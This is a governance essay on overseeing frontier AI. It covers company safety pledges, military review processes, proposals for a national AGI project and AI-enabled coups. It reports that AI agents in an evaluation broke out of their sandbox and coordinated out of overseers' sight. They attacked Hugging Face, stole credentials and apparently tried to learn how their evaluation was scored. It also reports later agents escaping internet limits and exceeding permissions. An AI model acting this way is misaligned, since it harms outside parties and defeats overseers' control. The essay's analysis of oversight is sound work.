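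On the day of the stock market listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds much like the old pledge, but Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing, from less than four weeks earlier, to mean that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own. If a model fails a test while a competitor is close behind, Amodei's speech and the policy point to different decisions.

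### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment. Not For Private Gain lists several occasions on which the company could have stopped:

1. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
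2. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.
4. The following weekend, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

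OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning as they work, but these monitors were not running on the evaluations. The company took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible for the intrusion. By then Hugging Face had found it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

Almost every internal check failed, and the victim's own security team did what OpenAI's monitors should have done. It isn't known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, would not have helped, because the harm came from testing an unreleased model. The Frontier Governance Framework has the same gap, since it mostly covers released models.

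Outside scrutiny worked better after the attack. Reuters reported how long OpenAI had taken to notice it. On 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation scored the agents. The public therefore did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account. But such evaluators depend on companies for access to records, and they cannot order a company to stop testing.

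Anthropic's and Meta's models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff left the models in environments that were not properly sealed.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra, a model that it thought might have critical hacking capabilities. After the attack, it paused some training and testing, promised new safeguards, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for critical models to its Preparedness Framework before it had such a model, but it had still not done so when it officially classed Astra as critical. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards for Astra as improvised.

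The August pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its monitoring had evidently improved, since it caught this incident itself and acted within days, whereas in July Hugging Face had found the attack first.

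Later that month the company faced almost the same choice as in the example. In internal tests, its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its permissions. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October.

This is the clearest case in which a failed safety test stopped a release. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman made the decision himself or the Safety and Security Committee insisted on it, so it is hard to know how much the company's structure contributed. Regulators and journalists were also watching after the Hugging Face attack, so another incident would have damaged OpenAI far more than usual. A company that shelves a model under those conditions might still release a similar one when it is under less scrutiny.

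## Who oversees AI work under military command

Officers, government lawyers, testers, auditors and members of Congress oversee a military AI programme. It has no investors, and no foundation or trust oversees its leaders. Some of the overseers have stronger powers than anyone inside a company, but they can act only on what the department lets them see.

### Commanders and lawyers

A unit's commander decides whether its troops use a particular AI system and can end its use immediately. Commanders are also legally responsible for how they use it. But their careers depend on completing missions, so they may find it hard to give up a tool that usually works.

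Command over autonomous weapons is becoming more concentrated. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The officials setting it up report directly to Hegseth. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they plan to propose a commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not pass the laws they want, they expect Hegseth to "delegate available authorities as necessary".

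Department policy also requires lawyers to review each new weapon before the military acquires it. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause needless suffering and whether troops can aim it at military targets. Their answers depend on what engineers and testers tell them, because they do not test the weapon themselves. Uniformed lawyers have a legal right to give independent advice, but they can still be removed from their posts. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks.

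ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on weapons that stop drones. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Troops under drone attack have good reason to want faster reviews, and these weapons mostly destroy machines, but the order also makes it harder to refuse a weapon.

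### The directive on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons need further approval under Directive 3000.09. The latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a valley for half an hour and attacks any tank it recognises. The main steps are:

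1. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the plan. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the drone will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area it was given.
2. Engineers and testers try the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it.
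3. Before troops receive it, senior officials review it again, with the test results and a full legal review.
4. If engineers later change the drone substantially, it needs new tests and may need another senior review.

Some weapons, such as supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles, are exempt from the senior reviews. The deputy secretary can also waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but the legal review must still take place.

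The directive applies only to weapons, which leaves a large gap. If a model proposes 200 targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds, the directive does not cover the model because it is not an autonomous weapon. A House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

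Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so the public does not know whether reviewers have ever refused one. Congress knows somewhat more, because the department must notify it of waivers. Congress has since added provisions on legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

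In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive, due in early September. He also told the department to review the directive every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual reviews could keep the rules in step with the technology, but they could also give officials regular chances to loosen them.

### Testers, inspectors and auditors

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were too lenient in testing their own weapons. The director approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to both the secretary of defense and Congress. A major weapon can't normally enter full production until that report is complete. The secretary may proceed despite a bad report, but Congress will have seen it. The office also publishes an annual report that omits classified findings.

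In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said it duplicated other testers' work and that the cuts would save over $300 million a year. The following year's budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). His point about duplication has some merit because the services do have their own testers, but those testers work for the organisations that want the weapons.

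A small test programme can miss an occasional fault in an AI model. If a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing no problem in *n* independent runs is 0.96ⁿ, which is about 66 per cent for 10 runs and less than 2 per cent for 100. Even a long test may miss faults that appear only in unfamiliar surroundings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learns to recognise vehicles in forests and then misidentifies them in a desert. The paper argues that no binding standards govern how militaries design, validate or deploy AI.

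The department's inspector general investigates waste, misconduct and complaints, and can demand documents. In December 2025 the inspector general's office published a finding that Secretary Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned air strikes from his personal phone, but it could not punish him. The secretary can block an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but has to tell Congress. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. On AI, the inspector general published a partly redacted report which found that two documents meant to define the role of the department's AI office were still drafts in June 2024.

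The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the department for Congress. It can examine classified programmes, though agencies have often resisted its requests about intelligence work, and its recommendations are not binding. In October 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of "responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to the review, the department reported 378 uses of AI. The auditors surveyed officials responsible for ten projects, including some that identify targets.

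Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, so their teams had at least looked for them. Four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The principles come from a 2021 memorandum and are not rules. The ten officials described their own projects, and the sample is too small to show much about others.

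According to GAO, the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and its officials didn't expect to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division now answers to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who is also responsible for speeding up the department's adoption of AI.

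### Congress

The armed services committees write the annual law that authorises defence programmes, and the appropriations committees fund them. Congress can end a military programme simply because it thinks it unwise. In 2003 it stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a DARPA project to look for terrorists in huge collections of personal data. But a classified part of the same law let some of the research continue for foreign intelligence, so the public could not tell how much had ended.

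Members of the committees can receive classified briefings. For a few of the most secret programmes, the secretary can limit reports to the chair and senior opposition member of each defence committee. These lawmakers may have no technical adviser cleared to help them interpret a failed test. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. Few members have done the same, because those who reveal secrets may lose access to classified information.

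In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would turn the review process in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. Liang reports that the bill would also require autonomous weapons to have fail-safes and records of how they selected targets, and would require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would do little to slow the military's adoption of AI, because it also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

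The bill would have the test office check that these weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", despite the proposed cut to its budget. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the bill would also create a command for autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests. The command would then test weapons that it was also responsible for promoting.

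The full Senate had not voted on the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The bill will expire if Congress does not finish it before 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony and a new subcommittee for investigations. A committee led by the opposing party will probably ask harder questions, but it still can't examine a programme without the department's cooperation.

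### Exemptions, secrecy and the courts

Many laws that apply to AI companies do not extend to military work. The EU AI Act's military exemption also covers private suppliers, so a company that makes a planning model only for the French army is outside the Act. It would have to comply if it sold the model to a hospital. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

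Classification also removes the check that outside researchers provide. They often find faults in commercial models by using them, but they can't test a model on a secret network or read a classified test report. Presidential rules forbid officials to classify information merely to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who might be embarrassed often make the initial decision on whether to classify it.

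The military can also withhold unclassified documents. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The doctrine and the reply can both be accurate, since the doctrine describes systems that may be used in the future.

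#### Why lawsuits often fail

In 1948 an Air Force bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia. Three of the dead were civilian engineers, and their widows sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report, saying it contained military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report, and its ruling established the modern state secrets privilege. The privilege can keep evidence out of a case or, if too little remains, end the case. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment.

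Other doctrines block many claims before secrecy matters. Federal law lets people sue the government for negligence, but excludes claims over injuries abroad, wartime combat and many policy decisions. Soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier can escape liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that warned the Pentagon about a model's faults might therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that didn't.

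When a case does proceed, judges often defer to officers' predictions about military harm. In 2008 the Supreme Court relied heavily on statements by senior officers when it lifted limits that a lower court had imposed on Navy sonar exercises to protect whales. The D.C. Circuit was similarly cautious in Anthropic's case.

#### What an employee can reveal

When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he publicly accused it of neglecting safety. A tester who resigns from a classified programme cannot publicly reveal what the tests showed. The law protects service members and most contractors' staff who take concerns to an inspector general or to Congress through approved channels. If they give classified defence information to a newspaper, they can lose their clearances and go to prison for up to ten years, even if the information reveals a serious danger. The approved channels work only if the inspector or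 lawmaker who receives the warning is willing to act.

### Safety devices for nuclear weapons

The long history of American nuclear weapons shows what happens to safety warnings inside a secret programme. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. In 1969 an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented the explosion. His memorandum did not become public until 2013.

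Sandia's engineers also realised that a fire could char a bomb's circuit boards until they conducted electricity, letting current bypass the safety switches. By the early 1970s they had a two-part solution. A "strong link" blocks the electricity needed for detonation until it receives a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a component that the bomb needs in order to explode, and it fails in a fire before the strong link does.

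In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned the Atomic Energy Commission that many bombs carried by aircraft were not safe enough, and recommended limiting their use until engineers upgraded them. New weapons had improved safety devices from 1977, but thousands of older ones did not. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes how Sandia's Robert Peurifoy spent years pressing for the upgrades while the Air Force preferred to spend money on new weapons.

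Pressure finally came from outside the programme. In 1990 the *Washington Post* reported on faults in nuclear weapons, and the directors of the weapons laboratories told a Senate committee about their concerns. That June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took one of the most worrying types of missile off bombers on alert. The House Armed Services Committee appointed the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes to investigate. They reported in December that, 16 years after Fowler's warning, only slightly more than half the stockpile had the new safety system. The rest did not meet the government's 1968 standard, which required the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to be less than one in a million.

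No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so officers who trusted the existing precautions were not obviously wrong, but the 1961 crash shows that they were relying partly on luck. The failure was also partly civilian, because civilian agencies owned the weapons laboratories throughout. Sandia's engineers could identify the fault and complain about it internally, but they could not withdraw a bomb from service.

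### The radiation experiments

Secrecy also protected officials who had harmed people. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retained it. Almost none of the patients knew what they were being injected with. In April 1947 a commission official ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that might "have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

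In 1953 US Defense Secretary Charles Wilson required voluntary, written consent from people in experiments on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. His memorandum was top secret, so some of the researchers it was meant to bind probably never saw it, and their subjects could not have known that they had these rights.

A House subcommittee published a report on radiation experiments in 1986, with little effect. In 1993 a New Mexico newspaper identified several of the people injected with plutonium, and public anger led President Clinton to appoint an advisory committee with access to government records. It reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored about 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. The committee thought most were unlikely to have caused physical harm, since they used small doses of radioactive tracers, and many had never been secret. It recommended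 compensation for some subjects and for the families of the patients injected with plutonium nearly 50 years earlier, who had since died.

### Discipline, security and responsibility

Defenders of military control can point to a much better record in submarine safety. In 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 men aboard, and the Navy responded with a programme called SUBSAFE. It requires records and inspections for every part that keeps the sea out, and a submarine can't dive to full depth without a certificate. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received full certification.

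No AI company has a safety record this long. Companies can also change their rules when a competitor catches up, whereas a military engineer who ignores an order may face a court martial. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes new Pentagon rules that make developers fully accountable for code written with AI. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. These rules would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because they cover code, not agents' behaviour. But military networks are separate from the internet, so agents on them would have had much more trouble reaching an outside company. Guards, vetted staff and isolated computers also make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model.

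The argument about clear responsibility is weaker in practice than on paper. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The commanders were known, but the Pentagon punished nobody, and it admitted the mistake only after journalists investigated. For AI, even the formal responsibilities are unclear. Military Times quotes Don Bacon, a Republican congressman and former Air Force general, as saying that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

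SUBSAFE works partly because technical specialists outside the submarine programme can refuse to certify a boat. Sandia's engineers had no such power over old bombs, and the department's responsible AI staff do not appear to have it over models. The loss of the *Thresher* was also public, and families and Congress demanded answers from the Navy. A failed test of a secret model would not create similar pressure, so the programme's leaders would have to impose the discipline on themselves.

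### The same failed test in two organisations

Suppose the model from the earlier example, which breaks out of its assigned folder in 4 runs out of 100, belongs to a classified programme. A headquarters wants to use it to write planning software in three weeks, but fixing the fault would take two months. At 500 tasks a day, it would break out about 20 times daily.

The model isn't a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not require a senior review. The most important decision may belong to the official who authorises software to run on the network. This official can refuse, but the board Hegseth created to remove such obstacles may be able to waive the authorisation requirement. The commander can also refuse to use the model, or accept the risk because an operation is about to start. Congress could cut off funding, though probably not within three weeks.

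| | AI company | Classified programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the failure | Testers, managers and the chief executive; a board committee if they tell it | Cleared testers, the programme manager and the commander; inspectors, auditors and a few members of Congress if the department tells them or they know what to ask |
| Who can halt use | The chief executive or the board; OpenAI's safety committee for its own models; the European Commission in the EU market | The programme manager, the network's authorising official, the commander and their superiors; Congress, usually much later |
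| Who may publish the result | The company; outside evaluators if their agreement allows it; staff, within the limits of confidentiality agreements and whistleblower law | Officials with authority to release it; members of Congress in rare cases; staff who leak it risk prison |
| Who can sue if the model causes harm | Injured people and customers; attorneys general for breaches of state law; large shareholders over the directors' decisions | Some injured civilians, if immunity and secrecy do not defeat the claim; generally not soldiers or people injured abroad; suppliers may have a defence if they followed the government's specifications |

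## Proposals for a single state or military AI project

Competing companies still do nearly all frontier AI work in the United States. Several proposals would merge their efforts into one national project or replace them with one. Most aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable. The proposals generally cover why the government should be involved in more detail than who would give the orders.

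### Who would be in charge

The best-known proposal comes from Situational Awareness, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running an AGI project, which he calls "The Project". The leading laboratories would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

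Aschenbrenner thinks the project would look more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, perhaps through a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. Company managers might then run the daily work while national security officials decided what to build and who could use it. He does not expect the researchers to become military employees, though he doesn't rule it out. He calls for a "sane chain of command" but does not say who would be at each level.

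The government has not yet acted as Aschenbrenner predicted, though his deadline has not passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked his forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure were holding up. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and nobody had used the Defense Production Act for such a project.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI and cloud companies, and asked for AI supplies to receive DX, the top priority rating. It did not name anyone to run the programme. The Army ran the original Manhattan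 Project, but these measures would give the government first claim on what companies produce without putting their laboratories under military control.

President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The programme is meant to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI. The Energy Department is linking the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories, and researchers will use them to train models for problems such as fusion power and new materials. The Secretary of Energy, a civilian, is in charge, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all agreed to take part, but they remain separate companies and still train their own models. The department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, so a later president could give the programme a more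 military purpose. But the department would probably need the companies' engineers and their much larger data centres to build a frontier model.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the most detailed design. She asks how to make an AGI project under direct government control less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. The board would lead the project jointly with officials from the executive branch.

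Her design would also require engineers to report to these leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The companies' safety policies, as she described them in 2025, required new tests at every doubling (OpenAI), fourfold increase (Anthropic) or sixfold increase (Google DeepMind). Under these rules, a project that increased its effective compute 64-fold would need six, three or two rounds of tests respectively.

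For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A faster channel helps only if the recipient is willing to act on the warning.

Other proposals would avoid giving one president command by sharing the project between countries. *AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for a temporary project led by a coalition of democracies, each with a fixed share of the votes. The argument depends on taking seriously the possibility that whoever first develops AGI could end up governing the world. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls such a project the most desirable feasible option. Its doubts are partly that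 the project might make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development would.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is a committee of officials and does not build AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Pete Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are also members. The committee reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Neither the chair nor any vice chair is a uniformed officer, but two of the four come from national security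 agencies.

Trump's announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), gave the Force the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government". Coordinating agencies means getting them to share information and work to compatible plans, not giving them orders they must obey. If Clayton thought a model that OpenAI was training was dangerous, nothing in the announcement would let him order the company to stop. But Ferguson's agency can investigate OpenAI, and Michael's department can reconsider its contracts with the company. A company that receives a request from all three may therefore treat it much like an order.

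The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that started the 120 days it has to advise Trump on how the government should handle AI. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and what they called "model control and accountability".

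*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that no new laws or rules were discussed. But the Force's leaders had already warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The charter reportedly proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to report hacks and other security failures.

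Michael is an awkward choice to build the reporting system. He negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote the case for excluding the company, and is responsible for speeding up the military's use of AI. A laboratory that reports a fault to him will be telling a major customer, who could use it in the next contract negotiation. But he can quickly warn the troops who use the model. A civilian agency that does not buy AI could collect the same reports with less risk of misuse, as long as it forwarded the urgent ones.

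On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate the department's AI cases and serve as its main contact with the Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December members of the Force met with the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

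Deadlines make the accord easier to check, but no penalty for missing them has been announced yet. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objects that Congress has not authorised the Force. The lack of authorisation limits what the Force can demand from companies and lets a future president abolish it at will.

### The case for one project, with replies

#### Protecting the models

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, so a spy who copies them has the whole model. He argues that no private company can withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence. In his view, security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection for data centres that only the government can provide. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that also found that stopping theft by a determined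 state may be impossible without government help.

The main reply comes from Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It accepts that one project would probably be harder to rob, but points out that a rival would also try harder and start earlier. Some invented numbers show how these effects compare. Suppose three companies each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights in a year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one model leaks is

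1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent.

A single project with a 10 per cent risk would be much safer than three companies that each had the same risk. If the project's importance attracted attacks that succeeded 30 per cent of the time, it would be slightly less safe than the three companies together.

A single project would not remove every weak point. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats the chip supply chain, the power supply and the staff as separate security problems, and one large project would have all of them. The government could also impose strict security requirements on several companies and help the companies meet them. The security argument therefore strongly supports government help, but it gives much weaker support to a merger.

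#### Ending the race between companies

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that pausing would let less careful competitors set the pace of AI development. A merger would remove this problem within the United States. The merged laboratory could spend two months fixing a fault without losing customers to an American rival.

Forethought replies that teams inside one project may still race each other, and that regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Japan's army and navy backed separate atomic bomb projects during the Second World War, so state control does not guarantee an end to rivalry. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine each other's models or publish research to look more responsible. Anthropic's decision suggests that the pressure to keep up can outweigh these benefits. But Congress has barely tried to regulate the race, so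 it is too early to conclude that only a merger would work.

#### The power to pause

With a single project, one decision could stop all frontier training in the country, which no chief executive can do now. Hastings-Woodhouse would give both the leadership and the technical staff the power to pause, and would require the project to show that each new stage was safe before starting it.

It is less certain that anyone would use this power. The commission wanted a programme dedicated to "racing", and the programme's director would find it hard to tell Congress that the race should stop. The bomb project began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany surrendered. Clayton has already rejected a pause on more advanced models, arguing that the United States should not back away while other countries go ahead, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head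 Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A board with binding authority could overrule a director with these views. But a president who wanted to continue might try to replace the board's members, so Congress would need to protect them from dismissal. The courts might not uphold that protection.

### The case against, with replies

A merger would remove the outsiders who are best able to spot a project's mistakes. Other laboratories have the expertise to test a competitor's claims and a commercial reason to expose its faults. Hugging Face's security staff discovered the July attack before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. In a secret national project, the only people with similar knowledge would work for the project.

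Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal checks to replace this scrutiny. A special audit team would examine how managers handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Engineers could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve each one. Szilard had no such procedure in 1945 and depended on Groves to deliver his petition. But staff would still need the project's leaders to respect the procedure, since secrecy would prevent staff from going to the press.

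A national project could also speed up the race with China. Forethought expects that China might centralise its own AI work in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Supporters can answer that combining the companies' computers would increase the American lead and leave more time for safety work later. The lead would grow only if the merger sped up the United States by more than China's response sped up China, and nobody has good evidence for the size of either effect.

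In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with the current approach of light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a national project, since few people would have access to dangerous models. But they think a national project would raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. These ratings are judgements, and both authors work at an institute that favours an international halt. Still, the comparison shows why people who agree that current oversight is too weak can disagree about a national project, partly because some worry more about terrorists and others about governments.

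Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development in one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The project could limit this concentration by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Laws could also ban it from lobbying or buying media companies. But a government project would share its models only as long as its leaders kept to the policy, whereas competing companies have to sell their best products to survive.

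### How AI could make a coup easier

The most serious version of the argument about power concerns coups. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In outline, it works like this:

1. A president who has lost an election orders the army to occupy the legislature.
2. He cannot do this alone. Officers have to pass on the order, soldiers have to carry it out, and technicians have to keep communications running.
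3. Any of these people can refuse, delay or warn others. A president who expects this may never give the order.
4. As AI takes over planning, surveillance and eventually the control of drones and robots, he needs fewer people.
5. If the AI systems obey him whatever he asks, hardly anyone is left whose refusal would stop him.

South Korea came close to the third step in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. A force of obedient robots would have carried out such an order.

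Forethought argues that a single project would make the danger worse in several ways. The project could keep its most capable systems to itself because it would have no competitors. If someone trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person, fewer outside experts would be able to discover it. Because the project would work closely with the president, there would be fewer independent centres of power to resist him.

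Aschenbrenner uses the same fear to argue for a government project. He thinks the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence might overthrow the government, and that courts, laws and constitutions have a much longer record of restraining power than company boards. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman supports the point about boards. But one of the checks he lists is generals refusing illegal orders, and obedient AI would weaken that check. Several companies are safer than one project only if they would resist each other's attempts to seize power, and a president might still win over enough of them.

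#### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a president's unlawful order needs the cooperation of *n* people. Each of them can stop it, and each refuses with probability *q*. If they decide independently, the order succeeds with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1, nine people in ten would obey. With 50 people, the order succeeds 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about 0.5 per cent. If AI that always obeys replaces 45 of them, only five people are left who could refuse, and the order succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 per cent.

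Real refusals are not independent. Soldiers in the same army hear the same legal advice and the same news. Suppose that half the time the president has a convincing excuse, such as a faked terrorist attack, and nobody refuses. The other half of the time, each person refuses with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but with 50 people the order now succeeds with probability

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 50 per cent.

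| People who could stop the order | Success if they decide independently (%) | Success if refusals are correlated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 59 | 66 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |

In the correlated case, adding more people cannot bring the chance of success below 50 per cent, because the same excuse persuades them all. Human refusal is therefore a weaker protection than the simple formula implies. But the correlation also weakens the argument about AI, because replacing 45 people raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points, compared with more than 58 in the independent case.

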